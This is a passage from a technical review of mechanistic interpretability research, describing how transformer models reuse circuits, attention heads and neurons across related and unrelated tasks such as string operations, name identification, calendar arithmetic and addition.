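With only the name circuit intact, the model slightly preferred the last item to the next one. In this test, the name circuit included every MLP block and head 0.1, but not heads 4.4, 7.11 or 9.1. The MLP blocks therefore cannot continue a sequence without information from the right heads. The other sequence circuits did better on the months task than the months circuit did, possibly because the search stopped at 80% and the larger number-word circuit contained more useful parts. Scores above 100% mean that some of the removed components had been pushing the model away from the right answer.

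Natural tasks are rarely related in a precisely known way, so in *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter encoder-decoder transformer on ten string operations. One stack of the model's layers processes the input and another produces the output. Six of the operations, including copying and reversing, act on one string, and the other four join two strings or remove one of them.

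Their circuits consist of single numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, a much finer division than whole heads. To find a circuit, they mixed each activation $a_i$ with its average value on the task, $\bar{a}_i$:

$$a_i' = m_i a_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{a}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted each $s_i$ to reproduce the full model's output while keeping the sum of all $m_i$ small. They gradually raised $\beta$ until each $m_i$ was close to 0 or 1, which determines whether the activation belongs to the circuit. They tested the method on four small transformers with known programs built into their weights, and it found every neuron correctly.

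The resulting circuits contained from 13% of the activations (for copying) to 39% (for prepending one string to another). Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.2 to 0.3. The index for reversing and swapping was 0.42, about five times the level expected by chance for circuits of their size. Appending and prepending had a slightly higher index of 0.46, but this is only about twice the chance level because both circuits are large.

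Overlap was again a poor predictor of whether one circuit could do another's task. The reverse circuit got only 1% of swaps right, and the swap circuit got 27% of reversals right. Among the circuits for operations on one string, the repeat circuit overlapped least with the copy circuit (0.27) but was the best at copying.

| Circuit | Its output for A B C D | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy on copying | Copy circuit's accuracy on this task |
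|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | A B C D D | 93% | 83% | 0% |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 86% | 90% | 0% |
| Swap | D B C A | 94% | 65% | 16% |
| Shift | B C D A | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Reverse | D C B A | 96% | 0% | 10% |

The asymmetry makes sense for echoing and repeating, which both begin by copying the string. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others. But the other five circuits in the table contain only about 42–57% of it, so the model may have several overlapping ways to copy.

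The method may also contribute to the asymmetry. When the copy circuit runs on another task, everything outside it stays at its average value from copying, which may push the model towards copying. On swap prompts, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 across all tokens but 0.01 on the tokens where swapping and copying give different answers, so it evidently continued to copy.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by leaving intact every activation that belonged to either one. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed the echo task correctly 78% of the time, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit alone. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% on the shift task, compared with 7% and 0% separately.

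This could mean that the circuits are modules from which the model builds other operations. Echo's output does begin like repeat's and continue with the letter that reverse puts first. However, the union of repeat and reverse was much worse at reversing than the reverse circuit alone (10% compared with 96%), so combining circuits does not simply add their abilities. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added activations may move the model's internal state towards one that it already associates with a different operation. It may also be that a larger share of the intact model performs more tasks. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would help test this.

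The circuits also depend on the type of ablation. Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages produced a reverse circuit whose overlap with the original was 0.21, half the overlap between reverse and swap. Changing the random seed made no difference. When zeros were used for both tasks, reverse and swap still overlapped more than most pairs, so the relationship between these tasks is more reliable than the exact list of activations.

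### One task in two languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its tokens but not the task. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the multilingual model BLOOM-560M the name task in English and Chinese. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

The researchers first recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream, which does not require corrupted prompts. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, and 0.48 between the English name task and an English past-tense task. Changing the task therefore altered which heads were active more than changing the language did, but a correlation of 0.48 still suggests that many heads are active in both tasks for reasons not specific to either.

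Path patching indicated that BLOOM used mostly the same duplicate-token, induction, inhibition and mover heads for English and Chinese, connected in the same order as in GPT-2 Small. The Chinese sentences were translations that kept the English order of names, so the circuit might depend on the order of names as much as on the grammar.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 Small with CPM-distilled, a separately trained Chinese model with the same architecture. The two models had nearly the same circuit, but GPT-2's negative mover heads had no counterpart in CPM. Instead, CPM had a copy-suppression head that read directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowered the logit of the repeated name.

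Two separately trained models cannot share heads, so this result is evidence only of a shared procedure. It suggests that training on either language favours the same sequence of steps. Similar English and Chinese circuits could therefore also have developed separately within BLOOM. The evidence for reuse in BLOOM is that both circuits use the same heads.

The past-tense task requires different steps in the two languages. Each prompt has a sentence about what someone does now, followed by one about what they also did yesterday, so English requires "walked" after "walk", while the Chinese verb stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B for this task because it was better at Chinese. Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 copied the verb in both languages. Removing them lowered the right answer in the model's ranking of tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

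English also required other components. Two heads promoted past-tense verbs in general, and the last few MLP blocks helped to produce the right form. Without these MLP blocks, the model ranked the past tense above the present only 47% of the time, which is about chance, down from 97%. In Chinese, removing them barely changed how often the right verb was the top prediction (about 25% of prompts before, 24% after). The low starting point makes the Chinese result less certain, but the pattern fits a shared copying step with an additional step for English.

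### Reading connections from the weights

All these circuits depend on the prompts that the researchers chose. The weights of a trained model are the same for every prompt, so a connection found in them cannot be an artefact of a particular template or corruption. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues measured whether a later head is set up to read what an earlier head writes. They used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced:

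$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

For an inhibition head and a mover head, $W_1$ describes what the inhibition head writes in response to its input, and $W_2$ describes how the mover head matches queries with keys. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. If the inhibition head writes in directions that the mover head's queries are sensitive to, the product and the score are both large.

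Applied to whole heads in GPT-2 Small, the score was too noisy to distinguish known connections from random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the 64 parts of each head separately, which they obtained with a singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads from one direction, writes along another and has a strength $s_i$. In inhibition head 8.6, one term's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's terms. Duplicate-token head 3.0 sent signals to the inhibition heads mainly through two terms.

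The researchers then changed the weights to test whether these terms mattered. Removing the highest-scoring term from a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. Keeping only the highest-scoring term in each inhibition head left a preference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the strongest term (the largest $s_i$) left 0.04. The connection therefore uses a small part of what each head can write, and that part is not the strongest.

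Merullo and colleagues used three of these terms to steer the mover head in the shopping-list task, so a connection identified from the weights also works outside the name task. They also found an inhibition head in Pythia-160m that affects a mover head mainly through one term, so the arrangement is not unique to GPT-2.

Analyzing the weights still involves choices. Merullo and colleagues knew which heads to examine from earlier experiments with prompts. Starting from one term of inhibition head 7.9, they could pick out many of the other heads in the name circuit without running the model. Their method found no dominant term for the connection from previous-token heads to induction heads, but the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues does detect that connection. The two measures agree well across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. They differ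 most on the strongest connections, where the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure.

The disagreement arises partly because the composition score gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are strong, while the projection kernel treats all directions in a head's subspace equally. The composition score also requires a single fixed matrix for matching queries with keys, which models with rotary position embeddings lack because the match depends on the distance between tokens. The projection kernel compares the query and key matrices separately, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it also recovered known connections in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

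A connection in the weights between two heads may still go unused on a given prompt, because the first head attends to an irrelevant token or other components outweigh its signal. In the Colored Objects task, for example, unmodified GPT-2 Medium made little use of the connection between its inhibition and mover heads.

The weights also do not show what a connection is for. Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 in GPT-2 Small is strongly connected to mover head 9.9, which neither head's role in the name task had suggested. They had to run the model on text to form a hypothesis about the connection's purpose. Head 8.3 attended strongly from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork", which suggests that it marks words that would plausibly come next. When they strengthened its signal on web text, the mover head attended slightly more to such words on average, but the effect varied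 between examples.

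## Does a model add months and hours with the neurons it uses for numbers?

GPT-2 Small uses several of the same attention heads to continue a series of months and a series of numerals, but an MLP block probably contributes most to finding the next item. Two tasks can use different neurons in the same block, so researchers have to examine individual neurons to find out whether the tasks share them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines them in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

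Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. There was good reason to expect a method other than ordinary addition, because earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles. On a suitable plane, the vectors for the twelve months form a ring with December next to January, so the model could move six steps round the ring from August to February without using any number above 12. Small transformers trained only on modular addition, where the count starts again after a fixed number as on a clock, do something like this.

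### Where the sum forms

The researchers gave the model four tasks: adding months to a month, days to a weekday, hours to a time on the 24-hour clock, and one number up to 100 to another. When the amount added was at most one full cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. It was right on 97% of the plain sums.

For each task, they searched the residual stream at the last token for a few directions that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. Their search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the directions until swapping activations along them between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". If $h_o$ is the vector for the original prompt, $h_c$ the vector for the other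 prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the directions, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

Everything outside these directions stays as it was. The best results came from 8 to 16 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream.

Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the amount worked in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after the block, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the answer worked in 85% of cases for months and 94% to 98% for weekdays, hours and plain sums. So the block seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks. The researchers ran the search separately for each task, so the method did not force the results to agree. The pattern was weaker for plain sums, where swapping just one of the two numbers before the block worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

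Feucht and colleagues also found the ring of months or weekdays in every layer at the position of the starting month or day. At the last token, where the answer forms, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. If the model had answered by moving around the ring, the answer's ring should have appeared by layer 18.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

If the block computes an ordinary sum in every task, the result of "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. The researchers tested this by patching the answer directions from sums into month questions. With "6+8=", the model tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if you keep counting past December, whatever month and amount the question mentioned. Across months, weekdays and hours, the patch at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was close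 to the model's normal accuracy.

Patching in the other direction is more informative, because it can distinguish a sum from a month. "One month after February" and "seven months after August" both lead to March, but their sums are 3 and 15. If the model stored only the resulting month, patching from either question into a plain sum should produce the same number. Instead, the patches produced 3 and 15. Patching from "six months after August" raised the probability of 14 and, unexpectedly, of 114. If answers with an extra hundred count as successes, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month.

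This method also recovered correct sums when the model's answer was wrong. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but the patch can still recover 30, the sum of 20 and 10. For month questions the model answered incorrectly, 63% of patches produced the right sum. In these cases, the model had evidently added correctly and made its error later.

### Numbers as positions on several circles

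The model appears to represent the sum with periodic features. A feature with period $T$ gives only the remainder after division by $T$, as an angle on a circle:

$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 all have the same position. One circle is therefore ambiguous, but several together can identify a number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explanation of the research by the company where much of it took place, works through 6 + 8 on three of them:

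| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Numbers up to 20 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14 |

The model can do a separate small addition on each circle, all in parallel. These three circles leave 4 and 14 as possible answers, and a circle with period 20 separates them. Llama also has circles with periods 50 and 100. All of these periods divide 100, so even together they cannot distinguish 14 from 114, which would explain the extra hundreds.

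The circle with period 100 can represent every number up to 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error can turn 14 into 15. Circles with smaller periods help because neighbouring numbers are farther apart on them, and on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

Other researchers had already found circular number features, though not in calendar questions. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit halfway round its circle often changed the number to match. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers in three models as points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and proposes that the models add by combining angles.

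To test whether the model uses the same circles for months, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums. For each period up to 150, they trained one probe to predict the sine of the sum's angle and another to predict its cosine. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 gave clear results. They then used these probes to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", whose sum is 7, they changed the position on each circle to the one for 6, expecting "June". On average, such changes shifted the answer towards the intended month, weekday or hour, even though the probes were trained only on plain sums.

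However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their usual size to steer the model, and the results still varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Later components may also use information that these circles do not contain.

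### The 28 neurons

A neuron in an MLP block writes along one fixed direction in the residual stream, so the researchers could look for neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in layer 18, they calculated how much of its output direction $d_i$ lies within the answer directions for a task:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye. It selected 28 neurons for plain sums (0.2% of the block), 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons in the three smaller sets were also among the 28, except one for hours.

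A random set of 16 neurons from this block would contain, on average, about 0.03 of the 28 used for sums. The Jaccard index for months and sums is only 57% because the set for sums has 12 extra neurons. These mostly have long periods, which matter less when the numbers are small, and only plain sums use the neurons with period 100.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off the 28 neurons and, separately, all the other neurons in the block. The results below cover amounts of up to one cycle for weekdays, months and hours.

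| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in this block | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

In every task, removing these 28 neurons hurt performance more than removing the roughly 14,000 others in the block. The 28 are not a complete circuit, since every other layer was still working in both tests. The model also stayed well above chance without them, so other components must supply some information about the answer. When only the 28 remained in the block, most of the new errors on plain sums involved two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold missed some neurons with long periods. These results do not show whether unrelated tasks also need these neurons.

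The neurons fall into groups by period. Each group responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", so it responds to the numbers involved rather than the type of question.

Multiplication inside the neurons may help the model to add angles. In Llama's MLP blocks, each neuron takes two readings from the residual stream and multiplies them, after passing one through a curved function. For 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mostly on the starting point and the other mostly on the amount. Products of this kind are useful because of a standard identity:

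$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The sine has a similar identity, so a few products of separate readings can give the position of a sum on a circle. In one neuron with period 5, for example, the first reading responds to start times that are multiples of five, and the second responds to amounts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five.

Each of the six neurons with period 5 contributes an arrow whose length varies with the inputs, and the six arrows add up to one that points roughly to the correct remainder. The model cannot have one neuron for each pair of remainders, because there are 25 possible pairs.

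Two other neurons indicate whether the sum is even or odd. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one. One would expect this error if the circle with period 2 helps to distinguish neighbouring numbers.

### What the account leaves open

Llama answers all questions about months correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the answer wraps into the next year. Wrapping also lowers accuracy from 100% to 61% for hours and from 95% to 65% for weekdays. For months, accuracy is 68% when the sum requires subtracting 12 once and 31% when it requires subtracting 12 twice.

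These errors are further evidence against movement round a ring, where crossing from December to January would be no harder than any other step. They also show that the answer depends heavily on how the model converts the sum into a month, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. The model might calculate the remainder after dividing by 12, or it might have memorised that 14 means February and 15 means March. Memorisation would fit the poor results for large sums, which are probably rare in ordinary text. Llama is also bad at explicit questions about remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, so it probably does not use a general method for finding them here.

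It is also unclear how the model numbers the weekdays. Patching between weekdays and sums gives the best match if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. The weekday task also relies mainly on periods of 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 12, although these mean Tuesday and Friday if Monday is 1. The model still correctly answers 90% of weekday questions with sums up to 14, so it must have some other information about the size of the sum.

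All of this evidence comes from one model, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why another might differ. In transformers trained from scratch on addition, whether periodic features appear depends on how the tokenizer divides numbers. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to calculate each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages circular features. If the answer is a single token, as small numbers are in Llama, several strategies work, and which one appears depends on the optimizer. Models trained on ordinary text learn about numbers in many other ways, so this result does not show that Llama's circles are accidental, but it makes it risky to assume that every model adds months as Llama does.

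### A bag of pattern detectors

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which is closely related to the model that Feucht and colleagues used. They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

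The main example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. Each one favours many numbers besides 158, but more of them favour 158 than any other number.

Activation patching showed that about 200 neurons in each later layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. To classify these neurons, the researchers compared the problems that activated each one most with the problems that fitted a given pattern. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as a detector for that pattern. This classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation. They chose the patterns by looking at neurons, so they may have missed patterns less obvious to people.

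Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy may not have fallen further because several kinds of detector support each answer. The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. More detectors matched the problems it got wrong, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. The model's errors therefore seem to come more from weak or inconsistent responses than from missing detectors.

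Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only one part of this mixture. But *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many of the detectors they found could also belong to a more organised procedure. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models that treat a three-digit number as a single token. In one example, they ran "347 + 231 =" (578) but replaced the units group's activations with those from "261 + 512 =" (773). The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of sums for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

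In a small sample of neurons, the detectors belonged to the groups for the digits they would help calculate. A detector for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that heuristics and structured calculation can coexist. However, their groups are very large. About 60% of the neurons in each layer belong to at least one group, so the groups are much less precise than the set of 28 neurons in layer 18.

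Both papers also found limits to reuse within arithmetic. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of the top 100 neurons for each digit position. The same neurons can therefore add numbers and months but contribute little to subtracting numbers. In contrast, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that many arithmetic neurons stay the same when an equation becomes a word problem or Python code. Feucht and colleagues did not include questions such as "what month is four months before July?", which would show whether models also use different neurons for subtraction in calendar tasks.

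### Addition in texts that are not sums

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They studied "features" rather than neurons. Features are the units of a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks, and they are active less often and are easier to interpret than neurons. In one pathway, features represent the sum as near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together, these point to 95. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) calls this a "coalition of heuristics".

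The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which has published one volume a year since 1960. The year of volume 36 is therefore 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature is active where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and should end at minute 45.

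These examples cover a wider range of text than the calendar questions, and the researchers found them by looking at where the feature was active, not by choosing similar tasks in advance. But the evidence comes from selected cases, and the imitation network reproduces the original only approximately. The evidence also doesn't show how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it determines which numbers to add.

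Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 make "9" more likely by default, but other features that respond to the form of the expression help direct the result into the multiplication. Similarly, Llama computes 14 before arriving at February. In both models, the part that adds is separate from the parts that determine how the sum is used.

### An algorithm, a bag of heuristics or both?

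Llama gets nearly half of the month questions wrong when the answer wraps past December, but its addition step often produces the right sum even when the final answer is wrong. Queloz and Beckmann's description of the mechanism as a "truly general and reliable algorithm" is therefore more plausible for the addition step than for the whole process from question to answer, for which it is too strong.

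The word "heuristic" can also mislead here by suggesting a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Two even numbers always have an even sum, so a neuron that follows this rule perfectly is never wrong, but it establishes only that the answer is even. If such rules cover every case and together leave only one possible number, they amount to an algorithm, even though no single neuron performs it. They are better described as a bag of heuristics if they miss some cases or respond differently to equivalent problems.

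Removing a group of neurons cannot easily distinguish between these two readings. A model without its detectors for even and odd sums should confuse neighbouring numbers whether those detectors belong to an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. A better test would compare problems that should be the same for a given group of neurons. For example, 6 + 8, 16 + 8 and 26 + 48 all add 6 and 8 in the units, so neurons with period 10 should write the same result each time. Errors should be small and similar in size for every pair of numbers if the neurons implement an algorithm, but larger for particular pairs if they form a bag of heuristics.

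Baeumel and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison. In layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, activations in the units group had an average similarity of 0.73 between problems that add the same units digits, compared with 0.54 between random problems (1 means they point in the same direction). The units digits clearly matter, but these neurons also respond to other things. Repeating the test with only the 28 neurons would be more informative because the units group is so large.

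Another test would move the inputs between tasks instead of the finished sum. Researchers could take the starting time from a question about 18:00 and substitute it for March in "four months after March". A shared addition step should compute 18 + 4 = 22, and the model should answer "October" if it converts the sum correctly. Even if the month was wrong, patching the result into a plain sum would show whether the addition had worked. The calendar has no eighteenth month, so rules learned only for months could not produce 22.

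Researchers could also test whether the detectors in later layers calculate the answer or only read it. A neuron in layer 24 that responds to results in a certain range might combine the original numbers itself, or it might respond to a sum that layer 18 has already formed. Researchers could replace the sum after layer 18 and check whether the neuron follows the new sum. If it does, the two accounts describe successive stages of the same process, in which a small group of neurons adds and a much larger group turns the result into a token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes this order for its main example, with MLP blocks 14 to 18 forming the sum and blocks 19 to 27 reading it.

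## Are shared components particular to related tasks, or needed for every task?

The 28 addition neurons help Llama with numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but all four tasks require a sum. Comparing only related tasks cannot show whether the components they share are particular to those tasks or needed for every task. Li and Subramani argue that earlier work on reuse, including the comparison of the name and colour tasks, did not distinguish between these two possibilities.

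They therefore compared six tasks, most of them unrelated, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage (CopyColors), and an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

### Consistency and specificity

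Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter on every prompt of a task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

Each task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. Li and Subramani also built circuits the same way from single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 230,000 to 350,000 neurons.

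The scores came from EAP-IG and, separately, from relevance patching (RelP), a version of attribution patching that calculates the gradient with modified rules. One rule holds every head's attention weights fixed, so a component's RelP score omits its effect on where later heads attend. Inhibition heads in the name task influence the output mainly through this effect.

Removing any large set of components damages a model. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random control, a set of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, taken from outside the circuit. They replaced the outputs of the removed components with zeros and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The necessity of a circuit is the extra damage from removing it, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

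$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task A falls when the circuit for task B is missing. With six tasks, the specificity gap of task A is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 55 when each of the other tasks' circuits is removed separately, the gap is 5 points. The table shows the average gap over the six tasks.

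| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

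Each task depended almost as much on another task's component circuit as on its own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but much less consistent. Component circuits covered most of what mattered on a single prompt, while neuron circuits covered a median of only 3.9% (EAP-IG) or 4.5% (RelP).

A model can use the same procedure for every prompt and still show low consistency. Many of the addition neurons in Llama respond strongly only to sums with certain remainders, so they matter for some sums and not for others, and can fail to recur in half of the prompts.

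The name task has a similar problem, because removing its neuron circuit did not change the models' accuracy on names. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which re-express the residual stream as a small number of active units. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the name prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

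In other respects, features behaved much like neurons. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components in the same model. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and somewhat more consistent, mainly because of addition. But they covered only 17% of the features that mattered on a prompt, so features did not provide both properties either.

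Removing even the more specific circuits reduced accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons or features eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's neurons or features still eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks.

Component circuits for different tasks had much in common, but neuron circuits overlapped less. The Jaccard index between neuron circuits was at most 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. However, a low index can still be well above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has 851 neurons and shares an average of 25 with each of the other circuits. The index is below 0.01, but random sets of these sizes would share only about nine neurons.

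Li and Subramani also took the components that recurred in every prompt and separated those shared by two circuits from those in only one. On five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that one, so these components may be noise from the attribution method, or parts that contribute to the task but cannot support it alone.

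Addition was the exception, since removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition but by an average of 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on some whole components that matter less for other tasks, which is compatible with the concentration of addition neurons in one MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B.

### How much of the result comes from MLP blocks?

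A whole MLP block is a coarse unit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuit components in the two Gemma models. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so these circuits would overlap heavily whatever the tasks were.

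Because each circuit contains nearly every MLP block, removing either one leaves the model with little accuracy on any task. The specificity gap would therefore be close to zero even if each block did something different for every task. The only large gaps between component circuits appear in the Gemma models under RelP, where no circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks.

The models also have too few MLP blocks for a properly matched control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, so a control from outside the circuit has none. Removing such a control probably does less harm, which makes the circuit look more necessary. The RelP circuits in the two Gemma models can be fully matched, and their average necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for the EAP-IG circuits. But the two methods select different components, so the control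 may not explain the whole difference.

Zero ablation is also crude, but it does not seem to cause the main result. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments using average activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. The component gaps remained small, and the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. A gentler test, which they mention but did not use, would replace each component's activation with its activation from the matching corrupted prompt.

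The scarcity of MLP blocks explains only part of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Each circuit contained between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If each circuit had contained the same number of MLP blocks but picked at random, only about three would have been in all six. Some MLP blocks therefore seem to matter for every task. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a more useful form, but did not examine what the blocks do.

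Of the three shared heads, head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to a marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it is mostly idle. Head 15.18 gives much of its attention to the digits in addition and to the names in the name task. Head 9.21 attends partly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

The circuits overlap much less when only attention heads are counted. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains every MLP block, so it shares all the blocks in the other five circuits. It has 29 heads, while the others average about 40, and it shares about eight with each. Counting only heads lowers the Jaccard index from 29% to about 12%.

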